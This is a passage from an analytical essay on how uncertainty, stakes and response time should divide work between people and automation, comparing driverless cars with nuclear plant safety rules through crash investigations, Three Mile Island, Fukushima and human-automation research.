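Even a perfect crash record of this type could not settle whether machines get worse faster, because it averages over easy and hard driving. Suppose that one mile in a thousand is truly unfamiliar, and that people crash at the same rate on every mile. Suppose also that a machine crashes a tenth as often as people on ordinary miles but twenty times as often on unfamiliar ones. Its overall crash rate is then

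0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.12

of the human rate, or 88 percent lower. Cummings would be right that the machine copes far worse with the unfamiliar, and supporters of full automation would be right that it makes the roads much safer. If a person could take over on exactly the unfamiliar miles, about a sixth of the remaining crashes would disappear. If people did all the driving instead, there would be eight times as many crashes. With numbers like these, it's worth bringing in a person for the rare cases only if doing so does not spoil the machine's performance in all the others.

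Developers also hope to reduce the number of unfamiliar situations. Waymo trains its software in a simulated world that can produce tornadoes and wandering elephants, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026). Cummings calls it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build such a world and to check it, and she expects deaths to follow. Waabi, another developer, replies that its simulator scores 99.7 percent for realism, a measure of how closely a vehicle's simulated driving matches its real driving. That answers part of her objection, but a simulator can be accurate about every situation its makers test and still leave out one they never thought of.

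Another approach is to build systems that can work out what to do in new situations. The Conversation describes Alpamayo, a set of models from the chipmaker Nvidia, as an attempt to have cars reason through rare cases without a separate rule for each. If this works, computers will be able to do the knowledge-based reasoning that Cummings said in 2014 was beyond them "for now". She now objects in Physics Today that generative AI can answer the same question differently each time, and that industry and academia do not want to deal with this uncertainty. Engineers can make a model's answers repeatable, but a repeatable answer can still be wrong. Reasoning step by step also takes time, and a car may have to act before the reasoning is finished.

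Today's driverless cars probably cope worse than an attentive person with some unfamiliar scenes, especially those in which people improvise signs and instructions. The size of the gap is unknown because nobody has published crash rates for people and machines across the same range of uncertainty, and the gap changes with each generation of software.

### Teams of people and machines

Cummings writes that a person and a computer together are "far more powerful than either alone, especially under uncertainty". Her best-known example is a 2005 chess competition against the computer Hydra, in which she says two novices with three computers beat both Hydra and grandmasters who had one computer each.

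This is roughly what happened, but Hydra was only one of the participants in an open online tournament where entrants could combine people and programs as they liked. The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were amateurs but not novices. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, later credited their victory to how well they directed their computers to examine difficult positions. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person can rarely improve on their moves. The example therefore shows that a person and a machine together can beat a machine alone, but that this advantage can disappear when the machine improves.

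Chess also has little of the uncertainty that matters here, as Cummings acknowledges, because both players can see the whole board. Her other example, a simulated search by several robots, is more relevant. An operator who could guide the automated planner achieved results up to 50 percent better than the planner alone. But 50 percent was the best case, and the operator could adjust the plan while the search went on, whereas a driver facing a sudden obstacle has to act at once.

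*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a much broader 2024 study by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. This loss was small but clear, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and was concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, showed more promise.

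Two of the experiments show why results differ. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI system 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. People could not tell when to trust the system and overruled it too often. In identifying birds from pictures, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI system 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Because these people were better at the task than the AI system, they were also better at noticing when it was wrong.

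Across the experiments, combining people and machines tended to help where people alone did better than the machine, and to hurt where the machine alone did better. That is evidence against Cummings's general statement about teams, but it fits her advice about uncertainty fairly well. If people really do understand an improvised road closure better than the software does, adding a person should help there. Adding a person may make ordinary lane keeping or emergency braking worse. The experiments were mostly unlike driving, though, because a person typically saw the machine's suggestion and then decided, without having to take control of anything moving.

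Cummings has found limits to teamwork in her own research. In the National Academies' record of a workshop on drones, *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), she describes a small experiment comparing supervisory control with manual control. Supervisory control helped in normal conditions. During a simulated accident it could slow people down, although they did no worse than with manual control. She concluded that putting people in charge of an uncertain situation is not enough, and that they also need help working through it. Johnson and Vera (2019) likewise warn that automation designed without regard to teamwork can make a job harder, so that it needs more people and training.

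One way to help is to show the person what the machine is responding to. Engineers at the robotaxi company Motional and at MIT have built a program called CW-Net, which translates a driving system's internal workings into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle". Jalopnik's *New MIT Study Explores Improving Autonomous Driving Tech* describes two of the road tests. In one, a car stopped near a traffic cone and the person at the wheel assumed the cone was the reason, but the display indicated that the system was responding to a stopped vehicle. In the other, the driver noticed that the system repeatedly failed to detect cyclists, and adjusted the car's speed and course. This is the kind of teamwork Cummings wants, but it required a person in the driving seat to watch both the road and the display.

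### The time that judgement takes

Flight 1549 was in the air for about three and a half minutes after it hit the birds. A little over two minutes after the strike, Sullenberger told air traffic control that he would land in the river. This was extremely fast for such a decision, but it was still about seventy times longer than the two seconds a car has when it approaches an object on the freeway.

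In the NTSB's simulations, some pilots reached a runway when they turned back immediately after the birds struck. When investigators added a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the simulated aircraft crashed. By the time Sullenberger understood his situation, he could no longer return to a runway.

Cummings mentions a button that seals the aircraft for landing on water as part of the machine's support for the pilots. The crew never pressed it because they ran out of time before they reached that part of the emergency checklist. The NTSB found that it would have made little difference, since the impact tore open the fuselage, but the example shows that even several minutes can be too short for two trained people to finish a checklist.

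Cummings's answer to the problem of time is that experts recognise what matters and quickly settle on something good enough, without comparing every option. This is plausible for a driver who is already watching the road. It does not apply to someone who is looking at a phone when the car signals for help, and her own research suggests that people find it hard to keep watching. She told Physics Today that in a four-hour driving simulation, people's brain activity fell after about 20 minutes on average, even when they were doing the driving themselves.

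Expertise also needs practice. Sullenberger had 40 years of mostly hands-on flying experience, but an article in The Economist, summarised by Electronic Design, argues that pilots like him are becoming the exception because younger ones rely more on automation. The same could happen to drivers. If people gain expertise by dealing with uncertainty, as Cummings says, the owner of a car that does all the easy driving and much of the difficult driving will become less and less expert. Keeping people involved for their judgement therefore becomes less useful over time, unless they train as pilots do.

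People can also supply their judgement in advance. In her interview with The Deep View, Cummings gives the example of emergency vehicles, whose flashing lights confuse the software. A car that recognises one nearby could pull over and wait until it has gone. Engineers would have made that decision months earlier, with plenty of time to think, and the car could carry it out without a driver. She also suggests limiting driverless cars to the places that suit them. Although she is critical of the companies, she calls slow city traffic their "sweet spot" and says she would like to see Waymo in every city.

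In the same interview she called driverless freeway travel the real test of the technology and doubted that Waymo would pass it. California's ban in November 2026 does not clearly confirm her doubt, because the worry she stated was the physics of high-speed crashes, whereas the cars near Burlingame failed to recognise a closed road.

### Detecting one's own uncertainty

A machine can hand over difficult cases to people only if it can detect that they are difficult. If the software classifies a steel plate as a shadow with high confidence, the car will not slow down or request human help.

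Software that recognises objects usually gives each answer a confidence value. The values are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that

P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

Software's confidence is well calibrated if, of all the objects it identifies with 90 percent confidence, 90 percent are identified correctly. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks, the type of program most used for vision, tended to be overconfident, and that a simple correction largely fixed this on familiar kinds of images. Two years later Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested such corrections and found that calibration got worse as images differed more from the training data. Confidence values are therefore least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where they matter most. Comparing the answers of several separately trained networks worked better but did not solve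 the problem. Overconfidence was still the concern at an October 2025 workshop described in USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don't Know What They Don't Know*.

Designers could make a car raise an alarm whenever it is even slightly uncertain, but most of the alarms could be false. Suppose a car identifies 10,000 objects and gets 10 dangerously wrong. A detector that catches 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest produces about 108 alarms, of which about 100 are false. If the car brakes at each alarm, it becomes a hazard to the traffic behind it. If a person has to respond to each one, that person will soon expect the alarms to be false.

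Uber's engineers faced this problem before their test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's report of 2019 reconstructs how the software interpreted her:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other object, not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other object |
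| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Other object, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It had tracked Herzberg for several seconds as she crossed the road, but each time it changed her label, it predicted her path as if she had just appeared. The designers had also not planned for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

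The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency response, so that the system could check the hazard or the safety driver could act, and false alarms would not cause sudden stops. After the delay, the car sounded a warning and began to slow gently, because Uber had ruled out full braking when a collision could no longer be avoided. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB said the probable cause was that the safety driver was looking at her phone, and it also criticised how Uber assessed safety risks and supervised its drivers.

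The car could have slowed down without correctly classifying Herzberg. When the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 45 mph and was about 52 metres away from her. Even with a half-second response, it could have stopped in about 39 metres. Repeated changes in the category of an object near the car's path are a clear sign of uncertainty. Engineers could have programmed the car to brake in response to that sign, but the software had no such rule.

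In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) notes that a human driver would probably have stayed stopped. The woman survived. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

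Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and published their reports in January 2024. The investigators found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, and the car was supposed to pull out of traffic after a minor one. One of its cameras still showed the woman's legs, but the software did not recognise that they belonged to a person under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have realised something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

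In Tempe the software kept reclassifying Herzberg, whereas in San Francisco it reached a wrong conclusion and acted on it. A rule that made the car wait whenever its confidence was low might have saved Herzberg, but it would probably not have helped the woman in San Francisco. She needed a rule that, however confident the software was, kept the car still after it hit anything that could be a person until someone had established where that person was. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behaved after a collision.

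The San Francisco crash also shows that a standard safe response, such as pulling over after a minor crash, can be dangerous when the software has misread the situation. Stopping is usually sensible too, and Koopman told Fortune (2025) that automated vehicles are generally programmed to stop and request remote assistance when they are unsure. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars did detect that dark traffic lights called for caution. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions, but also sent so many confirmation requests at once that the answers came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

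## Why do nuclear plants leave the first half hour to machines?

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stood in traffic until people responded to their requests. By contrast, engineers design nuclear plants so that operators don't have to act for about 30 minutes after a serious fault. Designers and regulators give this early response to machines because people need time before they can judge well. They do so even though Mary Cummings's argument would seem to call for a large human role, since the stakes in a nuclear accident are very high and its cause is often unclear at first.

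### What the machines do first

A reactor protection system uses sensors and circuits to monitor quantities such as power, temperature, pressure and the flow of cooling water. Engineers set a limit for each quantity in advance. A common arrangement has four sensors for each quantity and shuts the reactor down when the readings from any two pass the limit, so one failed sensor can't cause a shutdown by itself or prevent one that is needed.

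In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. To shut the reactor down, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets, the rods fall in, and the chain reaction stops within a few seconds. The rods also fall if the electricity fails.

After the chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. This heat is about 6 percent of full power just after shutdown and between 1 and 2 percent an hour later. In a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, 6 percent is 180 megawatts. If the water around the fuel boiled away, the fuel would eventually melt. Automatic systems therefore also start emergency pumps and, if the grid has failed, diesel generators to power them.

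The automatic response doesn't require a diagnosis. Low pressure in the reactor triggers the same response whether a pipe has broken or a valve has stuck open, because adding water is the right first step in either case. While the cause is still uncertain, the machine takes an action that is safe under nearly all the possible explanations, and people can work out afterwards which one is correct.

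### The 30-minute rule

*Early initiation of safety systems* (ONR, 2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains the rule most fully. If a fault needs a response in less than about 30 minutes, ONR expects safety systems to start automatically. They must also be able to keep the plant safe for that long without help, which may mean a bigger tank of cooling water.

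International bodies use the same figure. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) says plants should not rely on operators to start safety systems in the first 30 minutes. A plant that relies on an earlier action must justify it, and the crew must practise it regularly in a full-scale simulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests that a safety analysis might assume no action from the control room for 30 minutes and none from staff elsewhere in the plant for 60.

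ONR has not adopted the 60-minute figure and warns that an hour may be too short. It wants the analysis to allow 30 minutes for the control room to understand the fault, and then add the time for communication, travel and the work itself. If it takes 5 minutes to contact a technician, 15 for the technician to get to the valves and 20 to open them, the job is finished after 70 minutes.

WENRA counts the half hour from the fault itself, whereas ONR counts it from when the control room receives an indication of the fault. The two moments usually nearly coincide. But if the first alarm comes ten minutes after the fault, the crew has only 20 minutes to think under WENRA's rule and still has 30 under ONR's.

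ONR also sets out how to check whether an operator's action would come soon enough. In minutes after the alarm, the check amounts to

max(30, time to diagnose and plan) + time to act < latest safe moment.

Suppose a crew is ready to act after 12 minutes and needs 8 minutes to carry out the action. The safety analysis must still assume that the crew starts no earlier than minute 30, so the plant must be able to cope alone for at least 38 minutes. The 30 minutes are a minimum, and if the crew needed 45 minutes to reach a diagnosis, the plant would have to cope alone for 53.

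During the first half hour, operators may still start a safety system before it starts automatically, or step in if it fails to work properly. However, ONR says they must not be able to switch off or weaken a safety system that is responding correctly while the protection signal for it is still active.

The 30-minute rule is meant to make designers provide enough automatic protection. It is based on the assumption that operators make the most mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they do not yet understand. ONR says the figure was not derived from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, and that such an analysis would give a different answer for each fault and plant. It adds that the time available may not be the main influence on how well people perform, since procedures, displays and training also matter.

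The 30-minute rule covers only the accidents that engineers designed the plant to withstand. For severe accidents, which go beyond these, ONR uses realistic estimates of what operators could do. It still tells inspectors to treat claims about early operator action "with considerable caution", because operators have met such events only in exercises and in simulators with limited models. This complicates Cummings's argument, because people become more important when the planned defences have failed without becoming more reliable.

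In the United States, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1994) sets time requirements that must be met before a safety analysis can rely on an operator. ANSI now marks this edition as historical. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper on updating the 1984 version, describes simple timing tests, with deliberate safety margins, that designers can use to determine whether operators may start a safety system or whether it must start automatically. The European regulators start with one general figure and ask for reasons to depart from it, while the American standard provides tests for classifying actions as manual or automatic.

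American plants can also change an automatic action to a manual one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review plan, *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), gives this as an example of a change that, if it could affect safety, calls for a review of what the staff would have to do.

### How often do people and machines fail?

The NRC once tried to estimate what stricter rules on operator actions would achieve. NRC's *Item B-17* describes an evaluation from March 1982 of whether plants should automate more of their emergency response. For the calculation, NRC staff assumed these failure rates:

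| Who or what has to act | Assumed failures per demand | Failures in 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic safety controls | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Trained operators under early stress | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Trained operators later on | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

These are planning assumptions rather than measured rates. The NRC called the uncertainties "very large" and said a more detailed analysis could change its benefit-to-cost ratio by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. It estimated the changes would cost $72 million across 143 plants and gave them medium priority. In 2000 it closed the issue without new requirements, because better training, plant-specific simulators, new emergency procedures and safety studies of every plant had dealt with the concern.

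Even after the stressful early period, operators fail ten times as often as the automatic controls, so the failure rates cannot explain why plants hand over to people after half an hour. The better explanation is that a failure rate per demand covers only actions someone has already specified, such as starting a pump. It leaves out situations in which the specified action is wrong or nobody has specified one. People are in the control room largely for those situations, and an automatic system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may have no suitable response to them.

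The same figures show why it matters whether operators can cancel an automatic action. If they can only add to it, the response fails when both the controls and the operators fail, which would happen in

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

of cases, or one in a million. Now suppose that operators can also switch off a system that is working, and wrongly do so once in 100 times. The response then fails about once in 100 times, however good the machine is. The calculation borrows the 1982 figure for a different kind of mistake and treats the failures as independent, which they often are not, so only the contrast between the two results matters. A person can make a reliable machine slightly safer as a backup, or far less safe with the power to overrule it.

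The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) took the argument about time further in *Ironies of Automation*. She concluded that if a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary, however expensive. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Her example of such a process was a pressurised water reactor.

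She recommended other arrangements for failures that leave more time. Operators can shut a process down by hand if it can safely keep running for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If they have less time than that, but still enough to act, they can "buy time" with responses they have practised until they hardly need to think, which requires frequent sessions in a realistic simulator. If there are more steps than a person can complete in time, the machine should do some of them.

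Bainbridge also explained why someone who has not been controlling a process cannot immediately take over well. Operators need time to build up a picture of what the process is doing and will do next. In plants with manual control, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act immediately must do so with very little information. Bainbridge is better known for showing that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, but they would still have trouble taking over immediately even if they watched it perfectly.

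Her condition about not building the plant matters because a machine may also be unable to provide a response that a person is too slow to give. For a car that meets an unidentifiable object at 65 miles an hour, the equivalent would be to drive slower wherever the range of its sensors is too short for that speed.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. The reactor shut down automatically after eight seconds. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it.

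About two minutes into the accident, the emergency cooling system detected the falling pressure and started pumping water into the reactor. Less than three minutes later, the operators shut off one of its pumps and greatly reduced the flow from the other. They did this because an instrument showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. They had been trained not to let that tank fill up, since they would lose control of the pressure. But the leak was at the top of the tank, so water and steam were moving up through the tank while the reactor itself was losing water. A light on the control panel also suggested that the relief valve had closed, though it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

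More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages. The valve stayed open for over two hours, until a newly arrived supervisor suggested closing a second valve behind it. By then the reactor had lost much of its water, and about half of the core eventually melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

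This accident strongly supports the 30-minute rule. The automatic system took the right action, which didn't depend on identifying the cause, and the operators cancelled it within five minutes because they had misread the situation. Under ONR's present principle, they should not have been able to reduce the cooling while the protection signal called for it. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977, when they cut back emergency cooling after a similar valve stuck open. Their reactor suffered no serious damage because they noticed the leak after about 20 minutes and it had been running at low power.

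However, the accident does not show that the plant would have been safe without people. No automatic system closed off the leak, and the person who finally suggested doing so had not spent the previous two hours believing the wrong explanation. Human errors before the accident mattered too. Someone had left valves closed in the backup water supply to the steam generators, so its pumps started automatically but could not deliver water for the first eight minutes.

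Many of the changes the NRC later cited in closing its issue helped people instead of replacing them. One was to write emergency procedures around symptoms, such as falling pressure. A crew following them responds to what the instruments show and can start protecting the core before it knows what has broken. These procedures replace some knowledge-based reasoning with rule-following, which people do faster and more reliably.

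People can improvise repairs when they have more time, as they did at Japan's Fukushima Daini plant after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. All four reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then flooded the equipment that carried their heat to the sea, and three reactors lost that cooling. No procedure covered the damage. The plant's manager, Naohiro Masuda, had about 200 workers lay some nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand to connect replacement motors and pumps to equipment that still had power. He changed the order of the repairs when another reactor turned out to need them more urgently. The workers finished a little over two days after the tsunami, and all four reactors were cold and stable by 15 March.

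People improvised just as hard at Fukushima Daiichi, a few miles to the north. They took batteries out of cars to power instruments and pumped in seawater with fire engines, but three reactors still melted down. One important difference was that Daini still had a power line from outside, so its staff had working lights and instruments and could tell which reactor needed help first. Daiichi's staff often could not tell this in the first hours, and some believed that a cooling system in Unit 1 was running when it had stopped.

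The successful improvisation at Daini took days, and people had enough information to direct it. It supports Cummings's view that people can deal with a situation nobody planned for, but not the idea that they could have done so in the first seconds, when the automatic shutdown was already complete.

### Plants that need no operator in an emergency

Some newer reactor designs go further than the 30-minute rule and need no human action to stay safe. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), a review by NRC staff, describes two ways to achieve this. Inherent safety comes from the physics of the reactor. In large water-cooled reactors, for example, the nuclear reaction slows as the temperature rises. Passive safety comes from equipment that needs no pumps because it works by gravity or natural circulation, such as a tank of water above the core.

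American law now treats such plants differently. The NRC published its Part 53 rules for advanced reactors on 30 March 2026, and they took effect on 29 April, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the agency finished the rules more than a year before its legal deadline.

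Operators at existing American plants hold individual licences for the plant where they work. Under Part 53, facilities that do not rely on people for their core safety functions can instead use "generally licensed" operators, which reduces the need for site-specific licences (Orrick, *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Owners can also base the number of licensed operators on an analysis of their plant (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*, 2026). The NRC therefore regulates operators less strictly when a plant's safety depends less on them, but it still expects the plant to have some.

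The rules are still changing. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that a proposal of 1 July 2026 would amend Part 53 and several older sets of rules, and that the NRC hopes to send its commissioners a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that in October the agency finalised a narrower amendment on using data from government demonstration reactors.

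Part 53 is a limited precedent for fully automated driving, because these reactors use gravity and temperature for much of what a driverless car would leave to software, and these physical effects don't depend on recognising anything. A closer equivalent on the road is a shuttle so slow and light that it can hardly injure anyone. Even a plant that needs nobody during an accident still depends on the people who built and maintained it. The NRC staff's review warns that passive cooling is not absolutely fail-safe, because a maintenance worker can leave a valve closed or reinstall a part wrongly. The closed valves at Three Mile Island were a mistake of the same kind.

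### Does more automation make operators worse?

A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. More automation generally improved performance while it worked, but when it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had relied on more of it generally did worse. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. It gives a reason to doubt the 30-minute rule's assumption that operators can still be useful after the machines have had control.

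The rank correlation between degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to +1, was +0.51 in routine conditions and −0.34 after a failure. In a subset of six experiments, some of the automation only analysed information and some also chose what to do. The correlation after a failure was −0.90 in this subset, which suggests that people's performance after a failure suffers most when the machine starts to make the decisions. This estimate is much less secure than it looks, because not all six experiments measured performance after a failure.

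Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have studied nuclear operators for many years, doubt that the result applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after the automation failed, and it found no effect.

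In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea on a system that helps a crew carry out written procedures. Licensed crews worked with different degrees of automation in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation, but the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with failures.

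*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who also wrote the meta-analysis, replies that the study was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the system that helped the crew kept working, and a working aid should help people deal with a broken valve. The reply also objects that the study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance, and that its awareness test asked which readings were important, not what they were. The operators' own ratings of how well they kept up did fit the lumberjack effect.

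The objection about what failed seems to settle the narrow question of whether the study refutes the meta-analysis. But Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) reanalyses that study and three other simulator studies. In one of the others, from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators had to help when something failed. Experts identified and examined 17 moments when a crew had probably lost track of events, but did not find the expected decline in performance. Another study, at the French utility EDF, found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient without making people worse at handling failures. However, most of its participants were engineers who worked alone, so it provides little evidence about licensed crews.

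Wickens and colleagues reasonably regard the question as open for complex workplaces. The nuclear studies provide some evidence that trained crews can use a great deal of automation and still deal with a fault in the plant. They provide much less evidence about what happens when the automation itself gives wrong advice or stops. A car owner is worse off than either group of professionals, because they have no crew or simulator practice and the automated system may itself be what has failed. In these respects, drivers are more like the students in the meta-analysis than like reactor operators.

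### How far does the comparison with driving go?

| | Reactor | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Shut down and cooled | Usually stopped, but not in every place |
| Information | Engineers know in advance which quantities to measure | Cameras and other sensors must recognise an open-ended range of objects |
| Surroundings | Closed site with trained staff | Other drivers, cyclists, children, roadworks |
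| Unnecessary emergency action | Lost electricity and some wear | Possible collision from behind |
| Time before a person has to act | At least about 30 minutes by design | Seconds, unless the car can stop safely |

The biggest difference between a reactor and a car is that the reactor has a clearer safe state. A protection system can act without a diagnosis because shutting down and adding water is nearly always right. Braking is almost as dependable on the road, but stopping on a railway crossing makes things worse, and the Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman while moving to a safer place. Even a reactor's safe state requires continued cooling, as Fukushima showed, but operators know what they have to maintain.

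The differences between reactors and cars also affect the ban on cancelling an automatic action. An unnecessary reactor shutdown costs money but is rarely dangerous, so designers can prevent operators from cancelling it. A car that brakes hard for an empty bag may be hit by a lorry close behind. Perhaps a driver who can see the bag clearly should be able to overrule the brakes, but some drivers would then overrule them when the object was a child. The nuclear rule cannot be used to choose between those risks, because it depends on mistaken automatic actions being nearly harmless.

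Sensors make a smaller difference than the table suggests. The operators at Three Mile Island had many instruments, but none that directly showed the water level in the reactor. Engineers could identify that gap afterwards and add the missing measurement, but no list of measurements covers everything that might appear on a road.

Reactors also have 30 minutes because engineers designed them with larger tanks and more pumps. A car cannot gain time in this way, but it can leave a larger gap, slow down, or pull over, each of which gives a person longer to help. If it can do none of these, copying the nuclear arrangement would mean leaving the whole response to the machine.

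Operating a crane is more like driving a car, and ONR accepts that a crane driver may be able to respond to a fault in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already in control, there are few possible faults, they are obvious, and the right response is always to stop the crane. An attentive motorist who brakes for a child meets most of these conditions. Someone reading a book in a Level 3 car is not in control when the takeover request comes, may not know what has gone wrong, and may have to steer as well as brake.

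## How should uncertainty, stakes and time together set the degree of automation?

ONR lets a crane driver respond early because the driver will probably respond correctly in the time available. Applying the same reasoning to a car means asking which parts of the task a machine should do, how often person and machine would each make mistakes, and how serious those mistakes would be. Around 2000, a few researchers published methods for answering these questions. They included Thomas Sheridan, who had helped devise the first scale of automation levels.

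### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can do into four stages. Designers choose a degree of automation for each stage separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. Most of the aircraft examples in the table come from *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003). The car examples apply the same stages to driving.

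| Stage | In an aircraft | In a car |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Radar detects other aircraft | Cameras detect an object ahead |
| Analysing it | A display colours the terrain by its height relative to the aircraft | Software classifies the object and predicts its path |
| Deciding | A collision warning system tells the pilot to climb | Software chooses to brake and not to swerve |
| Acting | The autopilot follows the planned route | The car applies the brakes |

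Even at the earliest stage, a machine can affect what a person is able to decide. For instance, if an engine catches fire late in the take-off run, some aircraft delay the fire bell until they have climbed to about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed.

The main test of a design is how it affects the people who work with it. In *Designing automation for human use*, Parasuraman considers four such effects: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Designers then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be.

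For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended a high degree of automation for acquiring and analysing information, provided the automation is reliable. They also accepted it for low-risk decisions, but wanted people to keep more of the high-risk ones. If a high-risk decision is heavily automated, they thought a person should at least take part in carrying it out. They made an exception for urgent cases when nobody could respond in time, such as a reactor shutdown.

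This advice is hard to apply to a car. Decisions at 65 miles an hour are nearly always high-risk, which is a reason to leave them to the driver, but they are often also too urgent to wait for one. Designers need a way to weigh risk against urgency.

### Comparing expected costs

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed comparing the expected losses from a person's mistakes with those from a machine's. They distinguish misses, which are failures to respond to a real hazard, from false alarms, which are responses when there is no hazard.

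Let p be the probability that a hazard is present. Let m be the probability of missing a hazard that is there, and f the probability of a false alarm when there is none. The expected cost of relying on either the person or the machine is then

p·C_miss·m + (1 − p)·C_false·f

where C_miss is how much worse it is to miss a hazard than to catch it, and C_false is how much worse a false alarm is than correctly doing nothing. The machine should respond if its expected cost is lower. Writing h for the human and a for the automation, and rearranging, this means

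p·C_miss·(m_h − m_a) > (1 − p)·C_false·(f_a − f_h).

The left side is what the machine saves by missing fewer hazards, and the right side is what it loses by causing more false alarms.

The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that a hazard is present in one of every 1,000 situations in which a car might have to brake (p = 0.001). An attentive driver misses 10 percent of hazards and the machine misses 1 percent. In every 10,000 harmless situations, the machine brakes unnecessarily 5 more times than the driver. A miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm.

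In a million such situations there are 1,000 hazards, of which the driver misses 100 and the machine 10. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed hazard does 100, the driver's 90 extra misses do 9,000 units of harm, while the machine's roughly 500 extra false alarms do 500. The machine should therefore respond, because its errors do about 8,500 fewer units of harm in total.

Now suppose that conditions are unfamiliar and the machine misses 30 percent of hazards, while the driver still misses 10 percent. The machine misses 200 more hazards than the driver, which adds 20,000 units of loss, and it still causes more false alarms, so the driver should respond. With these numbers, the driver should respond whenever the machine's miss rate is above about 9.5 percent.

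Finally, suppose the conditions are just as unfamiliar, but there is so little time that the driver misses 900 out of 1,000 hazards. The machine still misses 300, so it should again be the one to respond, even though it fails almost a third of the time.

High stakes alone don't change the choice. If both kinds of mistake become twice as harmful, both sides of the inequality double, so the same side stays larger. But choosing wrongly also becomes twice as harmful, which can justify spending more on sensors or driving more slowly.

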